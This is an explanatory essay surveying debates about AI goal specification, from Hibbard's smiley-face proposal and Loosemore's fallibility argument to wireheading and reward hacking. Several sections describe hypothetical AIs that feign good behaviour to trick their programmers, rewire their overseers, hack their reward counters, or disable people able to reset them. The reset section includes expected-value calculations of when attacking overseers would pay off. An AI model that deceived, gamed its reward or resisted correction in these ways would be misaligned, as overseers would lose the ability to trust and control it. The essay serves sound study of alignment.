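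A real project in the early 1960s tried to find tanks in aerial photographs, and it went well enough for the army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he had heard a talk on tank detection about half a century earlier and had suggested there that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No known evidence shows that he was right. Gwern guesses that, as people retold the story, Fredkin's suggestion came to be reported as a finding.

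Learning programs sometimes pick up on the wrong feature. In 2016, researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. But even if the tank story were true, it would be only a partial analogy. The network in the story failed on ordinary new photographs, and nobody was searching for the one that would fool it most, whereas Hibbard's AI would choose what to create and could end up creating whatever fooled it most.

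### Magical categories

Yudkowsky turned the dispute into a general argument in *Magical Categories*, a blog post of 24 August 2008. He named the fallacy after "simple little words that turn out to carry all the desired functionality" of an AI, such as "happiness" or "good". His argument starts with the number of ways to sort pictures into smiles and non-smiles. A black-and-white picture with only four pixels can take 16 forms, which can be sorted in 2^16, or 65,536, ways. After a teacher has labelled ten of the 16 pictures, 64 ways of sorting the rest are still consistent with the labels. Yudkowsky's own example was a picture 256 pixels square, which allows 2^65,536 pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them, too many for any practical number of labels to narrow down to one.

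A learner therefore needs some built-in tendency to prefer certain ways of sorting over others, and its tendency may not match ours. The number of possible ways to sort is enormous, but it doesn't show how large the mismatch would be. Children face the same number of possibilities and mostly end up agreeing with adults about what a smile is.

Yudkowsky's better argument was about cases that nobody has met yet. People's ideas of happiness or murder depend on values they may not have had to apply before. An AI could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder. The Greeks had no life support, so nobody labelling the pictures would need to consider the question. He concluded that the real problem was communication, since no set of examples could convey the whole boundary of a category like "good".

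Yudkowsky separately objected that even an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile would, once powerful enough, "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". In this case the AI has learned exactly what its teachers labelled, but what they labelled is a bad goal. The objection is sound against valuing smiles but weaker against Hibbard, who wanted the machine to value the happiness that smiles, voices and body language reveal.

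### Counting faces

An example with invented numbers shows how the claims differ. Suppose a classifier gives each object a happiness score between 0 and 1, and an AI chooses whatever has the highest total score. A contented person scores 0.95, and a molecular smiley face scores 0.9 because the training examples included nothing like it.

While the AI is weak, it can't make any tiny faces, so it pleases ten people in its laboratory and scores 9.5 points. Years later, it can use the same resources either to support 10 billion contented people, for 9.5 billion points, or to make 10^20 tiny faces, for 9 × 10^19 points. It now prefers the faces, although the classifier hasn't changed.

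Suppose the AI instead has the classifier Hibbard had in mind, which scores a tiny face at exactly zero. The people then win, 9.5 billion to zero. A score near zero would not be enough, because at a millionth of a point each, the faces would still total 100 trillion. Now suppose the AI also has an option that nobody thought of during training, such as living human bodies that have no conscious minds but look and sound delighted, and that it could maintain a trillion of them, each scored at 0.9 by this classifier.

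| What the AI could make | How many | Total with the first classifier | Total with the better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented people | 10 billion | 9.5 billion | 9.5 billion |
| Molecular smiley faces | 10^20 | 9 × 10^19 | 0 |
| Mindless, delighted-looking bodies | 1 trillion | 900 billion | 900 billion |

Hibbard's classifier solves the problem in the second row but not the one in the third. His suggestion of averaging would help with the third, because the number of bodies would no longer matter and the people's average of 0.95 is higher than the bodies' 0.9. But real people have bad days, which lower their average, and if the bodies scored 0.99, their average would be higher than the people's.

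The disagreement is therefore about whether anything like the third row exists, and whether the AI would find it. Suppose the better classifier is badly wrong about only one possible object in a billion. Engineers who tested it on a million objects chosen at random would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing a mistake. A maximiser, by contrast, searches for the highest score it can get, and some of the highest scores may be mistakes, so excellent results in ordinary tests are weaker evidence about a powerful maximiser than Hibbard supposed. But the third row is only an assumption. Yudkowsky gave reasons to fear that a learned idea of happiness would contain such errors, but he could not show that it must.

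Hibbard's best answer is that people would object to the first mindless body they saw, and his revised AI would learn from the objection. That works if the AI still needs their approval and they find out in time. One reader of *Magical Categories* doubted they would find out in time, because an AI that counted smiles would behave well at first mainly to trick its programmers. It would gain almost nothing from pleasing them compared with what it could make later. In the example, it would be protecting 9 × 10^19 points rather than 9.5.

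### The error Hibbard admitted

Hibbard returned to the subject between April and July 2012, in an exchange of messages with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director. It was much friendlier than the one on SL4. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard still argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that it could, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to maximise human values with making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

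Hibbard also made a narrower argument. Even if there might be no perfect way to combine everyone's values into one utility function, an adequate summary of them should at least rule out human extinction, because nearly all reasonable people regard it as about the worst possible outcome. Muehlhauser objected that most people think there are fates worse than death, and that many would prefer extinction to the status quo if it caused little suffering. Hibbard changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal" but kept the rest of his argument, replying that natural selection does not create beings that generally want not to exist. The question of what counts as a human was more damaging, because an AI that counted the mindless bodies as people would not consider humanity extinct in a world full of them.

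By this time Hibbard accepted that there were technical problems with strict reinforcement learning, in which the agent's values are rewards from outside. He explained he had used the term loosely for any agent that maximises its expected future utility. He admitted he had no proof of a solution and attributed his remaining disagreement with Muehlhauser to intuition. He worried more about an AI that understood its wealthy owners' values perfectly and dominated everyone else on their behalf.

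Hibbard (2012) went further that September in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledging that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify the people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this the "true error" in his idea and declared the argument about smiley faces moot.

Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 subscriber, had told Hibbard much the same in June 2006, objecting that his AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which involves love, work, curiosity and conversation. Powell suggested that the AI could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. In his 2012 note, Hibbard credits two academic works for the point and not Powell. But Powell's objection was closer to the error Hibbard admitted than the smiley faces were, as was the drug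 that Yudkowsky had mentioned alongside the mannequins in 2003.

Hibbard wrote in his note that a new paper had replaced his old idea. The new paper built on his work on utility functions defined over a machine's model of the world instead of its incoming rewards. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, an annotated list of his writings, Hibbard says that the paper won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best AI safety paper at a conference that December, and that he became a research associate of the institute, which he had spent years criticising.

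### What Hibbard had meant

The argument resumed in 2022 without Hibbard or Yudkowsky. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compared learning human values with learning human faces, which AI systems could by then draw convincingly. In the LessWrong comments that October, one critic replied that drawing a typical face is much easier than building a face detector whose highest-scoring image is still a face. Another commenter answered that those image generators didn't work by maximising a score.

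Another commenter brought up Hibbard and accused Yudkowsky of attacking a straw man. Hibbard had wanted to train a model of happiness before the AI became powerful and then use that model as its goal. Yudkowsky had turned this into a goal of "smiles". A defender of Yudkowsky said that this missed the point, which had always been that a superintelligence would understand what people wanted but not care. The defender recommended a 2013 post called "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

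The critic of Yudkowsky was right about Hibbard's proposal. Hibbard wanted engineers to take the concept of happiness an AI had learned and make it what the AI cares about. He was not relying on the learning alone, since an AI may learn about happiness while studying the world, as it might learn about earthquakes, and still have no reason to make anyone happy. It remains open whether the engineers would install a good concept. A third commenter quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that the real problem was communication, which suggests that Yudkowsky too expected the concept to go wrong. The defender conceded that this was a better quotation, and the first commenter said he did not expect Hibbard's plan to work as written in 2001 either.

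The commenter who had quoted the remark about communication also pointed out that Yudkowsky's 2008 post had mocked the idea of training a neural network on winning and losing chess games, which is roughly how AlphaZero later learned to play, although it also searched ahead. Hibbard had better instincts about learning. He had told Muehlhauser that programs that learned language from large amounts of text already outperformed rules written by linguists, and he expected values to be similar. He was right that examples can teach a machine far more than anyone can write down, but wrong to think that greater intelligence would correct a mistake in the values themselves. Yudkowsky understood that problem earlier and explained it well, but his argument fell far short of justifying his confidence that every design based on reinforcement would be fatal.

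His defender in 2022 also suggested a more plausible failure than the smiley faces. An AI trained on people's judgements might learn what looks happy to its labellers, including when they are wrong. Anyone who has heard about molecular smiley faces can add them to the training data as negative examples, but labellers can't do the same with cases that fool them, because they would label those as happy too.

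## Would a superintelligence reject a goal it knew to be mistaken?

Hibbard trusted a superintelligence to learn what makes people happy. Other critics of Yudkowsky went further and argued that it would correct its makers' mistakes, even if they had given it the wrong goal. They reasoned that a mind able to outwit humanity would almost certainly notice that nobody wanted what it was doing.

### What paperclips are for

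Keith Henson, an American engineer, raised an early version of this objection in the SL4 discussion of paperclips in February 2004. He and Yudkowsky were discussing whether an AI could keep its goals if its parts were light years apart. Yudkowsky thought a paperclip machine could, because learning would make it better at pursuing its goal without changing the goal. Henson replied that the machine might start thinking about "what paper clips are used for". It might then switch from metal to plastic, or to report covers, which do a better job. Eventually it might reconsider whether to fasten papers together at all, and make magnetic media instead.

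Henson's machine reasons like a sensible manager at an office-supplies company, who makes paperclips because customers want their papers to stay together. Yudkowsky asked why what customers want would matter to a mind that wanted only paperclips, regardless of their use.

Yudkowsky also guessed that they disagreed because Henson had in mind a learning method that doesn't "cleanly separate model information and utility computation", such as reinforcement in a neural network. In such a machine, learning about offices might change its goals. Henson replied only that distant AIs would have different data even with a clean separation. Ten years later, people were still arguing about the same objection, but with different machines in mind.

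### Loosemore's nanny

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, developed the objection into a full argument, beginning with a 2012 essay, "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence". The psychologist Gary Marcus had just written in the *New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore answered that a machine this confused about pleasure would be equally confused about everything else, including whether a million amps would fry its own circuits, and so would never have become powerful.

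Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gave a more careful version. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities may be off, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short.
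2. It would also know that its makers meant something else. When it announced the dopamine plan, they would tell it that the plan came from a design error.
3. If it carried on regardless, it would be acting as though its conclusions could not be wrong, while knowing that they can. Loosemore called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
4. No coherent intelligence, let alone an unstoppable one, could tolerate such a contradiction.
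5. A machine that found this flaw in itself would therefore redesign itself to remove it, and would become safe.

*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, his 2015 revision of the paper, adds an argument for the fourth step: a machine that ignored an inconvenient fact about the dopamine plan would probably have ignored such facts throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

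Loosemore insisted that he was not assuming the machine would share human morals. He was holding it only to ordinary standards of consistency.

Loosemore blamed the nightmare scenarios on a design he called Canonical Logical AI, which stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and maximises a utility function. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which many simple units keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Because no single line of code holds the goal, no single error can ruin it. He counted people as about seven billion examples of swarm intelligence, and said no logical machine had reached human-level abilities. This comparison helps his case less than he thought, because nobody had built a swarm machine with human-level abilities either, and people often knowingly do things their parents or employers did not intend.

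He also proposed code that would check the machine's plans against what its programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good in 2011, but had warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to consult its programmers would rewire them before asking. That is a fair question about a machine with a firm rule against acting without permission, but Yudkowsky was describing a machine that scores satisfaction, and rewiring the programmers is the best way for that machine to pass the check. One LessWrong commenter found a loophole in the firm rule as well. The AI could get permission to build tiny robots that increase happiness, then use them to take control of the programmers.

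### Kruel's hotel

Alexander Kruel, a German blogger who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, defended Loosemore there and presented the argument as a proof. He assumed that the AI is superhumanly intelligent, wants to be rational in its beliefs and actions, can make mistakes, and has some choice about how to pursue its goal. He argued that human brains and literature contain overwhelming evidence that "make humans happy" does not mean covering the universe with smiley faces. An AI that chose smiley faces anyway would be ignoring this evidence, which contradicts the assumption that it wants to be rational.

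Kruel's best example was an AI with the goal "build a hotel". The instruction doesn't specify whether the hotel can be a few nanometres across or reach into orbit, so the AI has to work out such details, presumably with the same intelligence it uses for everything else. If it does this badly, Kruel argued, it will also be bad at improving itself and will never become dangerous.

The example works if the AI receives an English sentence and tries to find out what the speaker meant, but not if the programmers have supplied a function that already scores every possible building. If the nanometre hotel has the highest score, the AI has nothing left to interpret.

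Kruel also argued from the history of software, saying that newer programs crash less often than older ones and that IBM's Watson would have lost the quiz show *Jeopardy!* if it had started singing. In Kruel's view, engineers who overlooked such failures could not build a machine able to take over the world. Another commenter replied that the people clever enough to build the Chernobyl nuclear plant had not been clever enough to make it safe.

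They also argued about a Microsoft system that had watched people near a lift for three months and learned, without explicit programming, which of them wanted to ride and to which floor. Kruel cited it as an AI that served people's intentions without misreading them absurdly. His opponent suspected that it did have a goal, such as keeping journeys short, in which case a superintelligent version might fill the lift with robots that got in and out all day to bring down the average. Both were guessing about how the system worked, and its good behaviour was weak evidence about more powerful systems because it could do so little.

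### The Outcome Pump

The case against Loosemore draws on an earlier story about a machine that understands nothing. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 blog post by Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, containing a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also make some outcomes more likely than others to trigger a reset. If heads has a 99% chance of causing a reset and tails has a 1% chance, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times out of 100.

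The pump's owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is trapped inside. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button and avoids futures in which anyone presses it. A burning beam falls from the sky and crushes him as he reaches for the button.

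An example with invented numbers and only three possible outcomes shows why the pump produces the explosion. With the pump running, the chance of each outcome is its ordinary chance times its chance of avoiding a reset, divided by the sum of these products for all three.

| Outcome | Chance without the pump | Chance of avoiding a reset | Chance with the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 90% | 1 in 1 billion | 0.08% |
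| A firefighter carries her 30 metres away | 9.99% | 1 in 1 million | 9.1% |
| An explosion throws her 100 metres | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 90.8% |

The explosion initially had a one-in-10,000 chance and is now almost certain, although the pump has no wish to hurt anyone. If the owner rules out explosions, the chance of a rescue by the firefighter rises to about 99%, but only because the example has no fourth outcome. In Yudkowsky's story, the owner forbids explosions and his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

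Yudkowsky concluded that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality". In his example, the owner of a wish-granting device wants his mother alive, but he also cares whether she is burned or traumatised, and whether the family dog dies while fetching help. He doesn't forbid blowing up the building because the idea would never occur to him. One reader complained that Yudkowsky asserted that there are three kinds of genie (safe, unsafe and too weak to matter) but only gave an example of an unsafe one. The complaint is fair, because one disaster doesn't prove that every smaller wish would fail.

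The story also doesn't answer Loosemore by itself, because the pump can't know that it is fallible or that its owner meant something else. The story is about how much a goal has to contain, as Yudkowsky stressed in a note he added in May 2024, when people were disputing what he had once predicted about AI. To answer Loosemore, one has to add that a machine could understand everything its owner wanted and still act like the pump.

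### The genie that doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, made that argument in "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a reply to Loosemore's 2012 essay. He posted it on LessWrong on 6 September 2013, and it drew nearly 500 comments. Bensinger imagined a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up wailing in a heap of ashes. The machine understood him, was able to help and didn't hate him, but it had a different goal, and what he really meant was just another fact it knew about the world.

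Bensinger's main point was that programmers write the goal of a "seed" AI, an early version that goes on to improve itself, before they or the seed fully understand human values. The resulting superintelligence will understand those values but will pursue whatever the seed's code specified. The programmers can't consult the superintelligence when they write that code. They could tell the seed to adopt better values once it is clever enough to find them, but they would have to specify what counts as better, and they could get that wrong too.

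He accepted that programmers might build an AI to follow the real meaning of their instructions, but doubted that this would be a shortcut. A general account of what sentences mean could be harder to write than an account of what people value, and the AI would already need part of it to understand an instruction to work out what its programmers meant. If the programmers found code that made an AI care about their true intentions, they would have solved the original problem.

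Loosemore protested that Bensinger had answered the wrong argument. He said he had argued that a machine unable to see the contradiction in its own behaviour would not be clever enough to outwit people, not that an AI too dumb to understand "be friendly" would be too dumb to be dangerous. His protest is only partly justified. He had written in 2012 that dumb AIs "are not an existential threat", which lends itself to Bensinger's reading. But the argument from contradiction is a different one, and Bensinger's post did not address it directly. Readers downvoted Loosemore's replies so fast that many were hidden, and he complained that this was happening in a discussion of his own article.

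### A reason to switch

There is a simpler reply to Henson's version. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of a paperclip maker that considers switching to thumbtacks. The paperclip maker needs a criterion for comparing the two goals. If it values only the number of paperclips, it will judge both goals by that number and keep its current goal.

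The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gave a similar answer to a critic who thought such a machine might discover a worthier goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he replied that the machine's goal would then always have been to make paperclips only until something better came along, judged by a standard it already had. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects the point with the philosopher David Hume's argument that reason serves the passions and can't produce a passion on its own.

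These replies are true almost by definition. They tell us what a pure paperclip maximiser would do, but not whether anyone would build one.

Even a pure maximiser might change its goal because of other agents. Häggström imagined a more intelligent machine that can read the paperclip maker's code and orders it to preserve ecosystems instead. An AI might also change its goals so that it always honoured contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it. In such cases the AI changes its goal because doing so serves the old one. Loosemore's argument, however, required the machine to change its goal merely because it had learned what its makers meant.

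### Understanding, caring and engineering

The threads often ran together three separate claims:

- The AI can understand what its makers intended.
- The AI's goal refers to what they intended, so that learning more about their intentions changes what it tries to do.
- Engineers can give an AI a goal of that kind.

Both sides accepted that a superintelligence would understand people's objections to its goal. One LessWrong comment, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, explains that Yudkowsky expected the AI to listen to people's protests and know that its programmers now considered its goal a mistake, but carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted.

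Another commenter noted that people happily subvert the goals that evolution seems to have steered them towards. Someone who learns that sex evolved for reproduction doesn't usually stop using contraception. The comparison is loose because evolution has no intentions, but a third commenter's example avoids this problem. Suppose engineers try to build a killer robot, get one sign wrong in the code and produce a robot Gandhi. Few people would expect the robot to start killing when it learned what the engineers had wanted.

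Loosemore tried to illustrate his contradiction with a robot gardener whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planning system concludes that it must use a flamethrower, although it knows that the kitchen will receive only smears of charcoal. Going ahead would certainly be irrational, because charcoal is a failure by the gardener's own standard. But if the nanny's goal is to maximise pleasure, and the dopamine drip does maximise pleasure, the plan fails only by our standard. The gardener example therefore shows that a superintelligence would reject a bad plan, but Loosemore needed to show that it would reject a bad goal.

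### Two machines in one argument

In May 2015, Loosemore posted the revised version of his paper on LessWrong under the title *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. An early commenter described a hypothetical AI told to maximise benevolence as defined by a piece of code called B001, when its programmers would have preferred B002, and asked why it would rewrite itself to maximise B002. Loosemore answered that his paper had demolished this standard argument and that the commenter was writing as if the paper did not exist. He did not say why the machine would regard B001 as an error.

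A long quarrel followed over Loosemore's statement that the nanny had "good intentions", by which he meant only that it wanted to make people happy. A critic objected that wanting to maximise pleasure is not a good intention, and that calling it one made the drip look like the machine's mistake. Loosemore found this pedantic, but the critic had a point, because the argument depends on whether the machine is failing at its own goal or at its makers' goal.

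Other participants noticed that the two sides had different machines in mind. Loosemore's critics assumed that the goal sits in a compartment of its own, where new knowledge can't alter it. Loosemore assumed that the machine's goals and knowledge are made of the same material, so that someone would have to add a wall to keep them apart. One commenter compared adding the wall to designing a car whose wheels fall off at the press of a button, which is possible but takes extra work for no benefit. Another replied that removing the wall would not be enough, because the words in the machine's goals would still have to acquire the meanings people wanted. (Whether real AI systems have such a compartment is a separate dispute.)

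Loosemore also narrowed his claim. His paper had concluded that even the worst-designed logical AI would make itself safe. In the comments, he excluded any AI whose designers had not tried to give it empathy, comparing it to a bridge whose builders had ignored the weight of the people crossing it. This left him defending the claim about engineering, which is more plausible. He suggested that the AI should ask everyone on Earth about any forceful plan and drop the plan if a single person objected. This rule might prevent drastic actions, but it might also stop the AI from doing much else, since almost every large plan has an opponent.

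His most productive exchange was with a critic who pointed out that doubting one's facts is different from doubting one's values. A machine can be unsure about everything in the world and still have a fixed top-level goal. To have a reason to revise that goal, it would need a higher one. A wrong goal also wouldn't hinder it in gaining power the way wrong beliefs would.

The critic also worried that an AI's concept of "forcing people" might match ours in every ordinary case but differ in a strange one. Loosemore compared this to a foreign word that seems to mean "cook" but also covers carving initials on a tree and smashing someone's head with a rock. He did not think two swarm systems could differ in this way, because each of their concepts depends on many weak constraints. A few errors would therefore make little difference, and different minds should arrive at much the same concepts.

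The critic was right to doubt that the errors would be independent. Suppose 101 constraints define "force", and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of the constraints are wrong is less than one in a billion billion. But if the constraints all come from the same examples, so that misleading examples would make them all wrong together, the chance is 10%.

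The critic admitted to relying on a theory of learning that was certainly too pessimistic, and agreed that an AI could have a constraint against manipulation if manipulation was a natural category that different minds would all discover. Loosemore acknowledged that nobody could give a mathematical guarantee of how a swarm system would behave, and that he had not finished his own proof that its concepts would hold up in strange cases. They agreed that their dispute was mostly about how far the concepts of different minds converge. Loosemore made no such concession to those who had asked about B001.

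### Which steps survive

A superintelligence of any design would presumably know that it was fallible and that its makers had meant something else, so the first two steps of Loosemore's argument hold. Whether the other steps hold depends on how the machine is designed.

| Step | Fixed goal, kept apart from knowledge | Goal that refers to the makers' intentions | Values spread over many weak constraints |
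|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Carrying on would mean ignoring a known error | Fails: the plan achieves the goal | Holds: the plan misses the goal | Holds only if the constraints give weight to what the makers meant |
| 4. No superintelligence could behave this way | Fails: it reasons well about everything else | Plausible, because it would be ignoring evidence about its own goal | Unproven |
| 5. It would redesign itself to be safe | Fails: new values would serve the old goal badly | It would drop the plan, and might need no redesign | Possible, but Loosemore gave no proof |

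The argument therefore fails for the machine Loosemore was attacking and works best for one that already cares what its makers think. He was still right that nobody had shown every advanced AI must have a goal isolated from what it knows. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly criticizes decision theory for assuming that what an agent knows is independent of what it wants. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both served survival and growth. That is a good reason not to take the separation for granted, but it doesn't show that a machine without it would come to share its makers' values, since tigers' knowledge and values also evolved together and tigers don't share ours.

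One commenter in 2015 agreed that a fixed goal is dangerous unless it is exactly right, but thought that a machine able to rewrite its goals would also be dangerous, because after many rewrites nobody could tell what its goals would be. Loosemore replied that rigidity itself was not the issue, and that a machine faced with massive evidence against its plan could go into a safe mode. This would require someone to have designed the machine to treat its makers' protests as a reason to stop.

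## Would a powerful AI simply hack its own reward?

Loosemore expected a superintelligence to recognise a mistaken goal and drop it. Other sceptics thought it would keep the goal and fake success. A machine scored on making paperclips could tear up the planet for iron, which would take years and meet fierce resistance. Or it could change the score stored in its memory, which would take a fraction of a second and give nobody a reason to resist.

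The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach summed up this argument in a tongue-in-cheek tweet. His "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, states that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about the tweet, describes a version of Bostrom's paperclip maker that drugs itself into indifference and spends its days on the machine equivalent of a beach. The post also quotes an earlier version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which clever computers work out whether doing a task is easier than getting out of it, and some play stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

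The term for such cheating, wireheading, comes from experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put wires into rats' brains and gave them a bar that switched on the current. The rats pressed it compulsively instead of seeking natural rewards such as food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. Ordinary reward hacking exploits a measure that captures the task badly, as when a pupil memorises last year's answers, while wireheading interferes with the measuring itself, as when a pupil changes the marks in the teacher's book.

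Bach's joke rests on a serious argument. Yudkowsky and his allies say that nobody knows how to specify a goal so exactly that a powerful machine can't find a loophole, and the nearest loophole is the machine's own counter. It would be odd if programmers failed to make an AI value human life but succeeded in making it value real paperclips so firmly that it would accept no substitute. A cleverer machine would also find it easier to rewrite its own memory, but conquering the world would still be hard.

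### A thousand paperclips or a billion on the counter

The usual answer is that "reward function" can mean two things, and that only one of them tempts a machine to cheat. Suppose an AI has two plans:

| Plan | Real paperclips | Number on the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewrite the counter | 0 | 1 billion |

A machine could run a factory and make 1,000 paperclips, or rewrite its paperclip counter to read a billion and make none. If its utility function counts the paperclips themselves, it runs the factory, even though it can predict what the counter would read. A machine that tries to maximise the number on the counter rewrites it instead, because a billion is more than 1,000.

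The first machine also wouldn't replace its utility function with one that scores every outcome at a billion, for the same reason that a paperclip maker wouldn't switch to thumbtacks. Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, thought that whether an agent wireheads depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate the plan. An agent that uses its current function will refuse, whereas one that uses the function it will have afterwards can choose a function that gives it the maximum score.

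Omohundro had made much the same point by 2008 with the example of a chess program that counts its wins. Adding to the count without winning a game would bring the program no closer to its goal. The program would have reason to protect the count from tampering, because it needs accurate information about its performance.

This also answers the complaint that programmers who can't specify kindness couldn't specify paperclips either. A goal can resist the hack as long as it concerns something outside the counter, even if it isn't the goal the programmers wanted. One LessWrong commenter imagined an AI trained to play chess that fills the universe with boards piled high with microscopic pieces. Its makers would have completely failed to give it the goal they intended, but it would still have no interest in a fake score.

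The rebuttal leaves open which kind of machine engineers will build. Tomasik called his own conclusion speculative and said he had heard of real AI programs that wireheaded themselves.

### Guarding the counter

Even a machine that does care about its counter may be dangerous. After the hack, its owners may notice that it has stopped working and reset the counter. Suppose the machine scores one point for every year that begins with the counter at its maximum, and each year has a chance *p* of a permanent reset. Its expected score is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which adds up to 1/p, so the machine gains by making a reset less likely.

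| Yearly chance of a reset | Expected years at the maximum |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 1 million |

If the machine has a 10% chance of being reset each year, it gets ten good years on average. Disabling everyone able to reset it would cut the yearly risk to 0.1% and raise the average to 1,000 years. Suppose a failed attempt means an immediate reset and no good years. The attempt is still worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of success, because 1% of 1,000 is 10.

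The calculation assumes a patient machine. If each year counted for half as much as the year before, its expected score would be 1.82 with a 10% risk and 2.00 with a 0.1% risk, so it would attack only if it was at least 91% sure of winning. A machine that cared only about the present moment, or about reaching the maximum once, would have no reason to attack, so Bach's theorem works best for short-sighted machines.

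In one Alignment Forum thread, a participant asked why a machine willing to hack its reward wouldn't also hack its forecasts, so that it felt certain nobody would ever reset it. That would be much easier than taking over the world. Someone replied that the machine would judge this plan by its current forecasts, so it would foresee that feeling safe doesn't stop anyone from shutting it down. This answer holds for an agent that keeps its forecasts separate from its rewards, but a clumsier system might damage both at once and stop working.

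The user who started that thread feared that safety research could do harm by making rewards harder to hack, because wireheading might stop a dangerous AI before it became smart enough to threaten anyone. But companies want AI systems that do useful work. If a system only hacked its own reward, they would fix it or scrap it for another design, with or without help from safety researchers.

### The delusion box

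Several researchers turned these arguments into mathematics. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied agents closely modeled on AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, and gave each one a "delusion box" that let it change its own inputs as it liked. LessWrong's entry *Delusion Box* explains that a reinforcement-learning agent's utility depends only on its sensory input, so it would use the box to replace that input with whatever signals the greatest reward, regardless of what happens outside. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would similarly seize control of its reward channel.

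Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, so the agent could die. Under what they called reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement learner then behaved exactly like an agent whose only task was survival. This is another form of the incentive to guard the counter, because an agent that can give itself perfect rewards only needs to keep that ability. They compared the reinforcement learner with agents that sought a goal, good predictions or knowledge, and only the knowledge-seeker behaved entirely as they expected.

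Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne took the argument further in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022). They imagined a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that sends the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from past experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can easily test this by holding up a card with a better number to the camera. If the card works, the agent has reason to use whatever resources it can get to keep the card in place, including resources that people need. The conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the agent plans rationally, loses little by running such experiments and has no strong built-in preference for the explanation of its reward that its makers intended.

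In "Learning What to Value" (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed a way to avoid reward hacking. He distinguished a reward maximiser, which tries to bring about high rewards, from an agent that uses a utility function to choose between futures. The programmer Curt Welch replied online that there was no real difference between the two. He argued that any real machine must contain hardware that calculates expected utility and another part that picks the action with the highest result. The second part would be a reward maximiser, and a sufficiently intelligent one would discover that it could tamper with the first.

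Dewey answered that the agent might be able to tamper but would have no motive to, since tampering would not bring about a future that scores well on its current utility function. His argument was the stronger one. A chess program also picks the move with the highest evaluation, but altering the evaluator isn't one of the moves it compares. If it were, the program would still have to evaluate whether altering the evaluator helps to win the game.

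Tim Tyler, another frequent participant in these debates, raised a harder objection. He asked how anyone would tell a machine to maximise temperature rather than its perception of temperature. A machine that has only measured temperature with a thermometer could treat warming the thermometer as its whole task. Dewey accepted that he needed a clearer account of wireheading and a stronger argument. Tyler wasn't very worried, because he thought wireheading would become a serious problem only at a late stage, after AI had already done a lot of good.

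Hibbard's answer was to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its inputs. An agent that knows there is a candle under the thermometer would not count the reading as a warm room. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compared this with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He could predict from his model of the world that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cared about both now. He admitted that the method needs an accurate model, but thought that agents with inaccurate ones would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. But a model could be right about pistols and hair dryers and wrong only about what counts as a paperclip, and an agent with that model could be both capable and deluded.

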